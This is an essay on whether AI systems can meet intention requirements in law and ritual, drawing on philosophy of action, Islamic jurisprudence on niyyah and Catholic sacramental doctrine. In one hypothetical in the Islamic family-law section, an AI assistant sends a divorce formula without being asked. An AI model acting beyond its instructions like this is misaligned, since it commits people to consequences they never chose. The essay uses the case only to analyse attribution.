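# Can an AI System Satisfy Intention Requirements in Ritual and Legal Acts?

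## What does it mean to say that an act requires intention?

An intention requirement is a rule that an act has its religious or legal effect, or counts as a certain kind of act, only if someone means it in a certain way. Such rules are old and common. Muslim jurists require an intention for prayer, Catholic doctrine requires one in the minister who baptises, Jewish law requires a scribe to write a Torah scroll for the sake of its ritual purpose, and most serious crimes require a guilty mind. The people who made these rules had humans in mind. AI systems can now recite, sign and buy, so it is now a practical question whether an AI system could meet such a requirement itself, or whether a person could meet it in the system's place.

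Intention matters most where two acts look the same from outside. A mother may pour water over a child's head to wash it, and a priest may do the same to baptise the child. Thomas Aquinas argued that the minister must have an intention because washing can serve many purposes. Similarly, a novelist may sign her name for an admirer or to agree to a contract for her next book. A driver who aims at a pedestrian and one who never saw him might cause collisions that look identical on camera.

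The signing and driving cases differ in whether we need to know the person's state of mind. Anyone can tell the contract from the autograph by reading the text above the signature, without asking what the novelist was thinking. With the two drivers, the circumstances are only evidence of their state of mind, which the court must determine.

### Four jobs

In the water example, intention determines which act someone performed. In the signature example, it commits the novelist to a new duty. The pedestrian is dead in either case, but intention affects the degree of blame, which criminal lawyers assess by degrees of mens rea, the state of mind that a crime requires. In religious traditions, intention can also affect whether an act earns merit, a role it mostly lacks in secular law. Many traditions hold that a rich man who gives to the poor so that his neighbours will admire him earns little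 merit, even though he has still made a gift and the poor still eat.

An AI system could meet the intention requirement for one of these purposes and fail it for another, so a yes or no answer to "Can an AI system have intentions?" would not settle every case. Suppose a woman asks an AI agent, a system usually built on a language model that pursues a task over many steps by using tools, to look after her bills and her giving, and it sends a hundred euros to her landlord. The agent's instructions and records may show plainly that the payment was rent and not a gift, and that may be enough to establish which act it was. Whether the payment commits the woman depends on rules about who can bind whom, which a court might apply without examining the software. If the landlord is a swindler and the agent had signs of it, blaming the agent would require much more, at least that it could have known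 better. It is also hard to say what it would mean for the agent to earn merit by making a donation.

An act is valid if it has its religious or legal effect, whether or not it was sincere, praiseworthy or permitted. A marriage entered into for money, for example, is still valid. Capacity is the standing a being must have, such as age, sanity or religious status, before its acts can take effect. A six-year-old's will is invalid even if it is written correctly, because the child lacks capacity. Attribution means treating the act or state of mind of one person or thing as that of another, as when a shop assistant sells a coat and the sale binds the owner.

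Capacity and intention are easy to confuse in the case of machines. If a rule allows only adult humans to perform an act, a machine is excluded whatever intentions it might have, so its exclusion is not evidence that it has none.

Rules also differ in how they test for intention. Suppose a man at an auction raises his arm to greet a friend just as the auctioneer calls for bids. Under a subjective test, which depends on what the actor actually had in mind, he has not made a bid. Under an objective test, which depends on how a reasonable observer would interpret his words and conduct, he may well have made one. The two tests usually give the same result for humans, because people who act like bidders nearly always mean to bid. But a program can show every outward sign of bidding while it remains an open question whether it intends anything, and then the outcome may depend on which test applies.

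### What an intention is

Much of the modern philosophy of intention goes back to a short book by the English philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe, *Intention* (1957). Anscombe held that an action is intentional when the question "Why?" applies to it, in the sense that asks for the person's reason for acting. Someone who replies "I did not know I was doing that" denies that the question applies. O’Brien, in *Actions and questions*, calls the approach strikingly social, and it does begin with a question that one person can ask another.

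An action is intentional only under a description. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Anscombe, Gertrude Elizabeth Margaret (1919–2001)* (1998) illustrates this with Oedipus, who intentionally struck a man and, with the same blow, unintentionally struck his father. Often the answer to "Why?" is a wider description of the same action. A man is moving his arm up and down because he is pumping water, and he is pumping water because he is refilling the house's supply. Each answer gives his intention in doing what the previous description says he is doing. This is a fairly exact account of how intention could determine which act a person performs. On this account, pouring water is a washing or a baptism depending on which chain of answers is true of the person who pours.

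Anscombe doubted that a private mental event could constitute an intention. Speaks (2004) reconstructs her argument in *A guide to Anscombe’s Intention, §§1-31*. On this reading, any inner words that might seem to be the act of intending, such as "I hereby intend to be honest", could also run through someone's head as a joke. If this is right, a worshipper does not acquire an intention merely by reciting one silently, nor does a program by printing one.

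Anscombe's test faces objections as a definition, though. She tied intentional action to a kind of knowledge that people have of what they are doing without observing it, as a man usually knows the position of his legs without looking. Speaks objects that a dizzy man may know in this way both that he is falling and that dizziness is the cause, yet he does not fall intentionally. Someone who deceives himself about his motives, by contrast, acts intentionally but is wrong about why. Speaks thinks a weaker claim survives, that anyone who acts intentionally is doing something he believes he is doing.

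Anscombe took intentional action as the basic case, whereas Michael Bratman began with plans. People settle in advance what they will do, and in *Two Faces of Intention*, Bratman (1984) argued that these plans guide later conduct and coordinate it over time in ways that ordinary desires do not. Plans must also meet a stricter standard of consistency than desires. A man who knows he cannot both play basketball and finish a paper today can rationally want to do both, but he cannot rationally intend to do both. Bratman (1987) later treated intentions as elements of partial plans, which people fill in as circumstances change.

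Describing an intention by how it steers conduct leads naturally to a functional account, on which a system intends a result if the result guides its planning and conduct in the right way, whatever the system feels. Computer scientists have since written formal definitions along these lines. However, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) raises a doubt about treating intentions as plans. People do many things intentionally on the spur of the moment, so it is not obvious why every intentional action should involve a plan.

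Bratman argued that a person can do something intentionally without intending to do it. His example is a man who plays two video games at once, one with each hand, and tries to hit a target in each. The man knows he cannot hit both targets, because the machines shut down if he is about to, but trying for both improves his chances of hitting one. He hits the first through skill, and does so intentionally. If he intends to hit that target, he must also intend to hit the second, since he is trying just as hard for it. But it would be irrational to intend two things he knows he cannot do together, and his strategy is not irrational. He must therefore intend something slightly different, such as to try for each. Bratman thinks this view has the advantage of letting a concern with responsibility shape which actions people call intentional without distorting their account of what was in the actor's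 mind.

That separation helps in assigning blame. Suppose the man at the pump learns that the water is poisoned and keeps pumping, because pumping is his job and he does not care. Anscombe observed that "I was only doing my job" falls outside the range of answers that mark an action as intentional, and asked whether people can determine their own intentions just by saying what they are. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he poisons the household intentionally, although he neither intends nor wants the harm. The two accounts differ over whether to call the poisoning intentional, but hardly anyone would excuse him. *Anscombe’s Intention*, a teaching text from God and the Good Life, frames responsibility as a question of whether people knew, or should have known, that a given description was true of what they were doing. That question about knowledge can have an answer even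 when the intention is in dispute.

Unlike Anscombe's test and Bratman's theory, the philosopher Daniel Dennett's *Intentional Systems* (1971) was written with machines in view. Its central case is a chess-playing computer, and it describes three ways to predict the computer's next move. From the physical stance, one traces the effects of the electrical input through the circuits. From the design stance, one follows the program and assumes that nothing breaks. The best chess computers of the day were already too complex for even their designers to use either method, so an opponent did better to credit the machine with information and goals and work out the most rational move. Dennett called this the intentional stance, and an intentional system is anything whose behaviour people can explain and predict in this way. His later summary, *Precis of the intentional stance* (1988), adds that this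 holds "whatever its innards".

A machine qualifies easily on this view, perhaps too easily for law and ritual. Dennett said that the calculation comes out the same whether or not we call the computer's states beliefs and desires, and that adopting the stance is a practical decision, which a repairman may reverse. He did not claim that the computer really has beliefs and desires. He also warned that "Intentional", with a capital, covers the whole family of states such as belief, desire and hope, not just what someone means to do. Successful prediction is enough for a chess opponent who wants to avoid checkmate, but a judge deciding on a prison sentence or a religious authority deciding whether a prayer took place may reasonably want more. Dennett's standard looks adequate for determining which act an agent performed, or what its user can expect it to do next.

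### Acts that people perform by saying so

People perform many ritual and legal acts largely by uttering words. Austin (1962), in *How To Do Things with Words*, called such utterances performatives. Someone who says "I bet you sixpence it will rain tomorrow" is making a bet rather than describing one, so the utterance is neither true nor false.

Austin gave six conditions for such an act to go well. There must be an accepted procedure with a conventional effect, and the persons and circumstances must be right for it. The participants must carry it out correctly and completely. If the procedure presupposes certain thoughts, feelings or intentions, the participants must have them and must act accordingly afterwards. A fault in the procedure, the persons or the execution produces what Austin called a misfire, and the act is void. If the purser conducts a wedding that only the captain may conduct,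 the couple is not married. Insincerity or a failure to follow through is an abuse, which leaves the act hollow but still in effect, so a man who says "I promise" with no intention of keeping his word has still promised.

Austin deliberately treated an insincere promise as still a promise. He rejected the idea that the spoken words merely report an inward, spiritual act. In the Greek tragedy *Hippolytus*, the hero says that his tongue swore but his heart did not, and Austin thought that locating the promise in the heart gave the bigamist an excuse for his "I do". Taken alone, this view lends some support to the idea that a machine could perform such acts. Austin even mentions placing a bet by putting a coin into a totalisator, a machine that takes bets at a racecourse, though a business runs the machine.

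But Austin also required that the words be serious, which excludes jokes and lines spoken on a stage. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Speech Acts* adds the case of a man who says in his sleep that he hereby promises to climb the Eiffel Tower. He has not promised anything. On its account, a speech act requires speaker meaning, a concept from the philosopher Paul Grice. Roughly, the speaker has to mean to be promising, not just produce the sentence. A promise therefore involves two intentions, to make it and to keep it. A speaker who lacks only the intention to keep it still makes a promise, though an insincere one. On this account, there is no promise at all unless the speaker intends to make one. A liar does intend to make the promise he will break, so the fact that liars can promise does not show that a machine can.

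Austin's examples also show how hard it can be to say why an act is void. A stranger walks up to a new ship, smashes the bottle and names it the *Mr. Stalin*. The ship has no new name because nobody appointed him, so he lacked what Austin calls the "capacity" to name it. In another example, a saint in an old story baptises penguins. Either the procedure exists but is unsuited to penguins, or there is no procedure for baptising anything except human beings. Austin thought that the choice between these explanations made no difference in theory. It could make some difference for a machine that officiates at a rite. If the machine lacks only an appointment, the people with authority to appoint could supply it, but if there is no procedure that a machine can perform, a community would have to accept a new one.

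The American philosopher John Searle, a student of Austin's, described what such procedures consist of. In *Constitutive Rules* (2018), he distinguishes rules that regulate something people do anyway, such as driving on the right, from rules that create the activity they govern, such as the rules of chess. Rules of the second kind typically have the form "x counts as y in context c". They can also build on one another, so that saying certain words counts as making a promise, making certain promises counts as undertaking a legal obligation, and undertaking certain obligations counts as getting married.

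That form leaves open what goes into x. A community can include the performer's intention, or only the words and the setting. If Searle is right, whether an act requires intention depends first on the community's rules, and we can find out by reading them. There may be limits to what the rules can do. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reads her, Anscombe apparently held that some acts, perhaps paying, hiring and marrying, can only be done intentionally. If so, a rule that let a mindless device marry couples would create something other than marriage. The encyclopedia replies that people can do even these things unintentionally. This seems true of paying, at least, since someone who clicks the wrong button has still paid.

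### Whose intention it might be

A rule that requires an intention must also specify whose intention it requires. Suppose a charity offers its donors an AI agent that picks families in need each month and sends them money in the donor's name. The agent performs the act on the donor's behalf. An employee of the charity supervises and can stop a transfer. A programmer built the system, perhaps years earlier and without knowing any of the donors. The charity itself is an institution, and courts can attribute a purpose to it that no single employee holds. The donor means to give alms, the supervisor means to catch mistakes and the programmer means the software to work, but there may be no human who intends this family to receive this sum today.

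People can intend what others carry out for them. Anscombe considered a man who directs a project without seeing it and knows what is going on because he gave the orders, though she recognized that his workers might not follow them. How closely the donor resembles this director depends on the machine. A fixed machine follows steps that a person set beforehand, as in Dennett's example of a typewriter bell that rings when the carriage nears the margin. Nobody attributes an intention to the bell, and any intention behind the ringing was the maker's or the typist's.

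An AI agent chooses its own steps. Dennett's chess computers already did this to some extent, since a programmer could intend the machine to win without foreseeing or intending a particular knight move. When a donor uses an agent to give money to the poor, the arrangement resembles Bratman's partial plans, except that the donor sets the end and the agent fills in the means. Anscombe's chain of answers is then split between them. The donor can say why money is going to the poor, but if asked why it went to this family and not the one next door, the donor may have to reply, "I did not know I was doing that", in which case Anscombe's question no longer applies. If a rule requires an intention for that particular gift, either the agent must supply it, someone's intention must extend to the gift by attribution, or the donor's original general intention must be enough.

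## Can a machine form the intention that Islamic worship requires?

Muslim jurists base their rules about intention, or niyyah, on a saying of the Prophet Muhammad. *A Critical Study on The Juridical Position of Intention in Prayer* (Muzakkir, 2025) translates it as "actions are only judged by intentions". The Prophet gave the example of two emigrants, one who leaves home for God's sake and one who leaves to marry. Their journeys differ in worth even if they take the same road. As moral advice, the saying covers everything people do, but jurists also drew from it a narrower rule about when an outward act counts as worship.

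Paul Powers, a historian of religion, traced that rule through the manuals of medieval Sunni jurists in his book *Intent in Islamic Law*. According to Yahia's (2006) review, Powers found that niyyah both defines ritual acts and classifies them. It separates worship from habit, since a man who eats nothing until sunset may be fasting or may just be busy. It also separates one act of worship from another. The noon and afternoon prayers have the same number of units and the same movements, so niyyah determines whether a man praying in the afternoon is performing that prayer or making up the noon prayer he missed. Without niyyah, there are only gestures and postures. In Yahia's summary, intention distinguishes a person at prayer from an automaton.

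### Acts that need no niyyah

If niyyah serves to tell acts apart, it is unnecessary where nobody could confuse them. Yahia notes that medieval theorists such as al-Qarafi, an Egyptian jurist who died in 1285, exempted acts that are religious by nature from the requirement, since such acts could not be anything else. Jurists also exempt acts that achieve their purpose whatever the person intends, such as returning a friend's deposit or washing an impurity out of cloth.

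The four Sunni schools of law disagree about whether ablution before prayer requires niyyah (intention). The Hanafis hold that water cleans by its nature, so someone who washes the right parts of the body without niyyah may pray, although he earns no merit for the washing. Even getting soaked in the rain can be enough. But the Hanafis do require niyyah when a person has no water and uses clean earth instead, because earth does not clean. The Malikis, Shafi'is and Hanbalis require niyyah in both cases. The philosopher and jurist Ibn Rushd (Averroes) traced the dispute to whether ablution is pure worship or an act with an evident purpose, like washing off dirt.

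Machines can already perform acts that need no niyyah (intention). A washing machine can purify a prayer robe, and under the Hanafi rule an automatic shower could give a man his ablution even if he did not intend it.

### What the worshipper has to have in mind

Where the law requires niyyah, most jurists of the four schools place it in the heart rather than in spoken words. Muzakkir defines it as an inner act of the heart that moves a person to perform a religious deed in order to come closer to God. The Shafi'is count niyyah as a pillar of prayer, meaning one of its parts. The other schools call it a condition, meaning something outside the prayer that the prayer depends on, like ablution. The classification makes no difference for a machine, since a prayer without niyyah is invalid on either view.

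A prayer begins when the worshipper says "God is great". The Shafi'is require the intention to be present at that moment, while the other schools generally accept one formed shortly before. Many later Shafi'is also recommend quietly saying the intention beforehand, to help the heart, in a formula that begins with the Arabic for "I pray". Other Muslims reject the formula as an innovation, and it has divided modernists and traditionalists in Indonesia. Even its defenders do not treat the words as the intention. A worshipper who means the noon prayer but says "afternoon" by mistake has still prayed the noon prayer. A robot that recites the formula has therefore done only the optional part.

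Niyyah does not require fervour. Haeri, in *The Scowling "Shari'a"*, describes fieldwork in Tehran between 2008 and 2016 with a group of educated middle-class women, most of them retired teachers. Clerics told her that a prayer is legally valid without what Iranians call "presence of the heart", as long as the worshipper utters the intention formula correctly and recites the chapters of the Quran. One ayatollah said that ordinary people should simply get the obligation done. The women strongly disagreed, though their objection was mostly about a prayer's worth rather than its validity. A retired chemistry teacher said that she was the one who needed her prayers, not God. If the clerics are right, a lack of feeling cannot by itself make a machine's prayer invalid, because some valid human prayers lack feeling too.

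Yahia thinks Powers's account of niyyah is too minimal. If niyyah were only a decision at the start of the prayer, Yahia asks, why would jurists require it to persist throughout? Powers answers that the worshipper must simply not switch to intending something else. Yahia suspects that niyyah also involves sustained attention, which legal manuals leave to other disciplines. On this reading, jurists ask when an intention exists and when it is valid, but do not try to say what it is.

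That silence leaves some room for a functional account. A robot could represent its prayer as the noon prayer, begin its movements because of that representation and keep to it until the end. It would then have done the sorting that niyyah does. It is much harder to show that the robot did this to come closer to God. A programmer can write that goal into the robot's instructions, but under Muzakkir's definition the goal must motivate the worshipper.

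### Who can form it

A worshipper must also have capacity. For prayer, this means being Muslim, sane and discerning, or able to understand what one is doing. Jurists usually expect discernment from about the age of seven. *The Concept of Al-'Ahliyyah and Takyif Fiqhiyy for Autonomous Mobile Robots* (Yunos, Wan Saifuddin and Hamdan, 2024) explains that Islamic law distinguishes the capacity to hold rights and duties from the capacity to act with legal effect. Every human has the capacity to hold rights and duties from birth, and a fetus has part of it, since it can inherit. The capacity to act grows with understanding. A discerning child can pray validly but cannot make a binding gift of his property. Full capacity to act comes with puberty and sound judgement.

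Yunos and colleagues report a consensus among jurists that only humans have these capacities. The jurists cite a verse of the Quran in which the heavens, the earth and the mountains refuse a trust that man then accepts. Al-Taftazani, a fourteenth-century scholar, considered a case similar to that of AI. He held that a living creature other than a human would have no duties and no rights even if it had reason.

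Jinn are an awkward exception to the consensus. Muslims traditionally believe that these invisible beings, whom the Quran mentions, are also subject to God's commands. Later writers report that the Hanbali scholar Abu al-Baqa al-Ukbari, who died in 1219, allowed prayer behind a jinni because jinn are accountable and the Prophet's message was for them too. If he was right, a non-human being can lead prayer, provided that revelation addresses it. No revealed text addresses machines, and this objection to their leading prayer would stand however intelligent they became.

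Scholars who have written about AI mostly argue from what it lacks. *Kerangka Fiqh bagi Kecerdasan Buatan dalam Islam* (Ashaari, Subri and colleagues, 2026) reviews 33 papers that scholars from twenty countries presented in Doha in May 2025 to the International Islamic Fiqh Academy, a council of jurists under the Organisation of Islamic Cooperation. The eight papers that dealt mainly with capacity all concluded that an AI system lacks full reason, free will and moral awareness, so it is not an accountable being and cannot validly worship or make a contract.

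For worship, at least, this argument is incomplete, because a ten-year-old is not accountable either, yet his prayer is valid. The child has discernment, so the argument also needs the premise that a machine lacks discernment or that only beings whom revelation addresses can worship. Whether a machine has discernment depends on what it can do. Ashaari and colleagues criticize most of the papers for not distinguishing narrow tools from a possible general intelligence, but their own examples of present AI are face recognition, spam filters and basic chatbots, which leaves out AI agents. They think that even a general intelligence would lack a soul.

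*Artificial intelligence and being* (2026), an essay in The Week, argues that AI is not an intellect because it lacks niyyah and accountability. Someone who also argues that AI cannot form niyyah because it has no intellect is reasoning in a circle, because each claim depends on the other.

### Alms and pilgrimage through someone else

Islamic law would be fairly accommodating to the donor who lets an AI agent decide which family receives her money. Zakat, the alms that Muslims owe each year, requires niyyah, but the owner may pay through an agent. The Hanafis, and the Shafi'is on their prevailing view, accept the owner's intention at the time she hands the money to the agent. She need not know who will receive it, provided the recipient belongs to one of the classes that the Quran names. Hanafi jurists let a non-Muslim deliver zakat, although he could not form the niyyah for it himself,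 because they held that the intention of the person who gave the order is the one that counts. An AI agent could take his place as long as it keeps to eligible recipients, since the donor's general intention is then enough and nobody has to intend the particular gift.

For the pilgrimage to Mecca, by contrast, most jurists let someone who is permanently unable to travel send a proxy, and heirs may send one for the dead. The proxy enters the pilgrimage intending to perform it for that person. In a well-known report, the Prophet heard a man say that he was answering God's call on behalf of someone named Shubruma. The Prophet asked whether the man had made his own pilgrimage and, when he said no, told him to do that first. Shafi'is and Hanbalis therefore require the proxy to have made his own, while Hanafis disapprove of a proxy who has not but accept the pilgrimage he performs.

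The sick man's wish to send someone is not enough, because the proxy must form an intention at the rite itself. A robot that circled the Kaaba in his name would therefore not meet the requirement. Jurists explain the difference between zakat and pilgrimage by what each act consists of. Zakat is a payment, which reaches the poor whoever carries it, while pilgrimage also involves a worshipper's body. The daily prayers are wholly bodily, and no living person can delegate them.

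### Contracts, marriage and divorce

Jurists give intention less weight in contracts than in worship. The parties make a contract by declaring it, and jurists differ over whether the intention behind the declaration matters. Yahia reports that Powers found the Hanafis and Shafi'is more formal, looking mainly at the words, while the Malikis and Hanbalis pay more attention to purpose, especially when a regular contract serves an unlawful end.

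The standard example is a sale and buy-back called *bay' al-'inah*. A lender sells a man some goods for 110, payable in a year, and immediately buys them back for 100 in cash. Each sale looks valid by itself, but together they amount to a loan of 100 at ten per cent interest, which Islamic law forbids. A jurist may accept the two sales if he judges them by their wording, but will reject them if he judges them by their purpose. Ercanbrack and Ali (2024), in *The new legalities of Islamic contractual interpretation*, studied how Malaysia's Shariah Advisory Council interprets this transaction and conclude that the state's wish for uniformity and certainty has displaced the jurists' traditional inquiry into intention.

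A trading program can produce the right words every time, so a formal approach suits it better, much as the objective theory of contract does in common-law countries. But the words must still come from consenting parties with legal capacity. Ashaari and colleagues raise the case of a robo-adviser, which invests a client's money automatically, where nobody intends or consents to the particular trade when it happens. If the program is merely a tool, the natural reply is that the client consented in advance by setting the terms.

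In family law, jurists usually give even less weight to private purpose. Yahia writes that all the schools play down intention in declarations of marriage. The historian Baber Johansen attributes this to a concern for social stability. In divorce, an explicit formula such as "I divorce you" takes effect without any inquiry into the husband's purpose. An allusive phrase such as "go back to your family", which could mean several things, generally dissolves the marriage only if he meant it to. Hanafis also accept circumstances, such as a quarrel about divorce, as proof that he did.

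The Prophet is also reported to have said that marriage, divorce and taking back a divorced wife are serious matters whether people speak in earnest or in jest. Most jurists therefore hold a man to a divorce he pronounced as a joke. This goes further than Austin, who excluded jokes from the utterances that take effect. The jurists reason that the joker chose to say words he understood, and that the law, not his wishes, determines what follows from them.

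The rule about jest lets words bind a speaker who does not intend their effect, but he must still choose the words. A divorce is void if a man pronounces it in his sleep or while insane. Suppose a husband's AI assistant misreads an angry message and, without being asked, sends his wife an explicit divorce formula. The words are clear, but he did not choose them, and the assistant has no marriage to dissolve. If he had told it to send them, it would have been his messenger, and jurists have long allowed a husband to divorce through a messenger.

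*Intent in Islamic Law* (2007), another review of Powers's book, adds that the same jurist may use one word for the intention behind a ritual and another for the intention behind a killing. Evidence that an AI system can form the intent that a contract or a crime requires would therefore not show that it can form niyyah.

### Recordings, slaughter and robot imams

Muslim authorities ruled on machines in worship long before chatbots, because mosques could play the call to prayer from a tape. In *AlKafi 1373*, Malaysia's Mufti of Federal Territory's Office says that a recorded call is not sufficient. It compares the device to a caller who is insane or drunk, whose call is invalid because he has no intention. It also cites a fiqh council's 1986 resolution that mosques must give the call live at every prayer time.

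A recorded call to prayer differs from a drunk man's call because the man on the tape was sober and intended to call people to prayer, and the person who presses the button intends it now. The comparison is weakened further because Hanafis and Shafi'is do not generally make niyyah (intention) a condition of the call. The Mufti of Federal Territory's Office makes a better argument, that the Prophet told "one of you" to give the call when the time comes, and that the call is a bodily act which two people cannot share. The medieval jurist Ibn Qudamah held that one man may not even finish a call that another began. For the same reason, the intention of the man on the tape cannot combine with that of the person who presses the button.

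A live broadcast is different, at least for some purposes, because a person is still reciting and the equipment only carries his voice. Certain verses of the Quran call for the hearer to prostrate, and the Mufti of Federal Territory's Office quotes a fatwa by the Egyptian mufti Hasanain Makhluf that treats recitation over the radio or a loudspeaker like recitation from behind a wall. According to Hanafi manuals, however, someone who hears such a verse from a trained bird or an echo has no duty to prostrate. A chatbot with a synthetic voice seems closer to the bird than to the loudspeaker, since no person is reciting.

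Some slaughterhouses have used a recording for the blessing that a Muslim says over an animal. Most schools require the slaughterer to say God's name, and the Shafi'is recommend it. The International Islamic Fiqh Academy resolved in 1997 that a recording cannot replace the slaughterer's own words, although the meat is lawful if he forgot to say them. Since meat can be lawful without the words, something other than the sound must matter. The Academy accepted mechanical slaughter of poultry under certain conditions, and it let one spoken blessing cover a whole batch as long as the line does not stop. The operator's blessing is then attributed to the cuts that the machine makes.

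A robot could not serve as an imam, because the congregation's prayer depends on the imam's own prayer being valid, which takes niyyah and capacity. In *Sharia Ruling on Salat behind Telephone, Radio, and Television* (2023), the International Islamic Fiqh Academy also required the imam and the congregation to share a place and a time, and ruled out following an imam's voice or image on a device. A robot at the front of the mosque would share the place and time, but it would not be praying. Using it to relay the voice of an imam in another city would not solve the problem, because he would not be in the same place as the congregation. A robot that only teaches children the movements of prayer raises neither problem, because nobody follows it as an imam.

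### Chatbots

In *AI, Authority, and Intention in Religious Decision Making* (2024), the anthropologist James McGrail asked Muslims in Singapore about a short story called "Doa.com". In the story, a young man named Lukman visits his parents' graves, where visitors normally buy a smart card that recites the prayers for them. The card machine is broken, and he finds he cannot pray without it. Some people told McGrail that this could never happen. Others said it already had, because they had been to funerals where a CD or a Spotify playlist supplied the prayers. A third group saw no problem, saying that Muslims have always used technology.

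One man distinguished older devices from generative AI by the niyyah (intention) behind them. He said that a radio listener can know the speaker had the right intention, whereas ChatGPT draws on Wikipedia, Reddit and many other sources outside the accepted legal ones, and did not cite sources for its opinions. He concluded that it could never have Islamic intentions. In a survey of fifty Singaporean Muslims, several respondents argued that even a human-like AI could not convert to Islam, partly because it would have no soul and no genuine convictions. McGrail does not report how many said this, and the survey is too small to represent Singapore's Muslims in general.

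The objection about sources concerns trust more than niyyah. It would apply equally to a careless human teacher. A chatbot could overcome it by drawing only on recognized legal texts and citing them, but this would not give the chatbot any more intention. The respondents who mentioned a soul and convictions were closer to the jurists' concern.

Several religious teachers told McGrail that the problem has a simple solution, which is for believers to treat the chatbot's answer as a starting point and check it against traditional sources. McGrail writes that this way "the locus of intention returns to the user", but he doubts that people will take the time to check, because the attraction of a chatbot is that it answers instantly.

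The teachers' reply seems right about advice. A woman who learns from a chatbot how to make up a missed prayer, and then makes it up with her own niyyah, has prayed validly if the instructions were correct. But the reply doesn't cover a machine that performs the worship. Lukman could have checked every word on the smart card and still not have prayed. At the end of the story, a janitor lends him a book of supplications and they read the prayers together.

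### What the fiqh bodies have resolved

The papers presented in Doha led to the International Islamic Fiqh Academy's short *Resolution No. 258 (3/26) Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which makes developing and using AI permissible by default, subject to six conditions, including that the purpose be lawful and the use honest and transparent. None mentions intention. The documents before the Academy included the *Riyadh Charter on Artificial Intelligence for the Islamic World* (2026), an ethical charter by ICESCO (an intergovernmental Islamic organization) and SDAIA (the Saudi data authority) that 53 countries approved in March 2025.

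Later statements concerned religious authority. In November 2026, Turkey's Directorate of Religious Affairs brought together 100 representatives from 52 countries in Istanbul, as Malatya Haber reported in *Uluslararası Fetva Kurulları İstişare Toplantısı* (2026). In their final declaration, they said that people should not regard AI applications as an authority for issuing fatwas, according to Haberler's *Diyanet'in fetva toplantısı sonuç bildirgesinde yapay zeka uyarısı yer aldı* (2026). A week later, the secretary-general of Egypt's Supreme Council for Islamic Affairs similarly said that AI tools are not an approved religious reference, as Al-Shorouk reported in *أمين الأعلى للشئون الإسلامية* (2026). A mufti needs learning and standing as well as good intentions, so these statements would hold even if a machine could form niyyah.

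The Academy left open whether AI should have legal personality and recommended a study of the question. The most permissive of the eight papers on capacity, by the Malaysian scholar Muhammad Akram Laldin, sets out three possibilities: AI has no capacity at all, it has a limited capacity to hold rights and duties, or it might in some contexts acquire the capacity to act. Laldin suggests that the law might recognize what AI does in managing property or carrying out automatic contracts, while the humans involved remain responsible. He does not extend this to acts that require niyyah. Legal personality would not make AI capable of those acts, since companies have legal personality and cannot pray.

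## Would a sacrament performed by a machine be valid?

In one respect, Catholic doctrine requires much less of a person who baptises than Islamic law requires of a person who prays. An atheist can baptise a dying child as validly as the pope can. He has to use water, say the right words and intend to do what the Church does when it baptises, but he does not have to believe in any of it. If the intention does not require faith or devotion, it is reasonable to ask whether a machine could have it.

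The Catholic Church has seven sacraments, rites that it believes Christ instituted as signs through which he gives grace. They include baptism; the Eucharist, in which a priest consecrates bread and wine; and penance, in which he absolves someone who confesses. Each consists of matter and form, together with an intention in the minister, the person who performs the rite. *Gestis Verbisque* (2024), a note on validity from the Vatican's Dicastery for the Doctrine of the Faith, defines the matter as the human action through which Christ acts, often with a material such as water or oil, and the form as the words that give this action its meaning. In baptism, the matter is a washing with water, and the form is a sentence in which the minister says "I baptise you" and names the Father, the Son and the Holy Spirit. Sacramental intention is the minister's intention to do at least what the Church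 does.

A good intention does not make up for the wrong words. The Dicastery issued its note because ministers had been inventing formulas, including one that baptised people in the name of "your dad and mom". Those baptisms were invalid, and some priests discovered years later that their ordinations were invalid too, because ordination requires baptism. A machine, by contrast, could repeat the approved words perfectly every time, but its intention would be in doubt.

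### Why an unbeliever can baptise

Catholics hold that a sacrament works *ex opere operato* ("by the deed having been done"). The grace comes from Christ through the rite and does not depend on how holy the minister is. The Church worked this out largely in a dispute with the Donatists, a North African movement that broke away after 311 over a bishop they falsely accused of handing sacred books to the persecutors. Pohle and Preuss explain in *The Conditions of Valid Administration* that the Donatists thought a minister in grave sin could not confer a sacrament. Augustine answered that this would make their own baptisms uncertain, since they had secret sinners among them too. He held that Christ baptises, whoever pours the water. Gregory of Nazianzus compared a sacrament to a signet ring, which leaves the same mark whether it is made of iron or gold.

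In his *Summa Theologiae*, the thirteenth-century theologian Thomas Aquinas applied the same reasoning to the minister's faith. He argued that a minister works as Christ's instrument, and an instrument's other qualities do not affect the result, just as water runs through a pipe whether it is silver or lead. A minister who thinks baptism achieves nothing still knows that the Church means something by it, and he can intend to do that thing.

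Cardinal Louis Billot, a Jesuit theologian, gave an example of how little the minister needs to understand. A man preparing for baptism is about to die, and only a pagan is nearby. The dying man asks the pagan to pour water on him and say the words, with the intention of doing what the dying man intends to receive under the law of Christians. The pagan can form a sufficient intention just by agreeing. According to Pohle and Preuss's *Baptism*, anyone can baptise in an emergency, even someone who is not baptised.

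Bad motives do not invalidate a sacrament either, provided they concern what happens afterwards. In Aquinas's example, a priest who baptises a woman so that he can abuse her sins gravely, but she is baptised. A man who performs the rite to mock it confers nothing, because he does not intend a sacrament. Catholic doctrine is stricter about intention here than most Muslim jurists are in cases of divorce, since they hold a man to a divorce he pronounced as a joke.

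### Instruments that move themselves

Aquinas discusses the minister's intention in the third part of the *Summa*, question 64, article 8, available from CCEL as *Whether the minister's intention is required for the validity of a sacrament*. His main argument is that washing can serve many purposes, so the minister's intention is what makes it a baptism, and the words he says express that intention.

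Aquinas also considered an objection that would support the validity of a sacrament performed by a machine. If the minister is only an instrument, his intention should not matter, because the success of a piece of work depends on what the craftsman intends and not on what the chisel does. Aquinas replied that there are two kinds of instrument. An inanimate instrument has no intention, only the motion that its user gives it in place of one. A human minister is an animate instrument, who also moves himself because his will moves his limbs. He must therefore put himself at the service of the principal agent by intending to do what Christ and the Church do.

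A robot arm that follows a fixed program is an inanimate instrument. An AI agent is harder to classify because it chooses its own steps, but the self-movement Aquinas had in mind comes from a will. An agent without a will is still an inanimate instrument, so someone must be using it, and it could not be a minister if it acted on its own. An agent with a will must intend what the Church does, like any other minister.

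Aquinas required an intention even from wicked ministers, though he once compared them to lifeless instruments, such as a workman's axe, through which Christ can still work. He called them lifeless because they lack charity, not because they lack a will, so the comparison doesn't show that Christ could use a machine in the same way.

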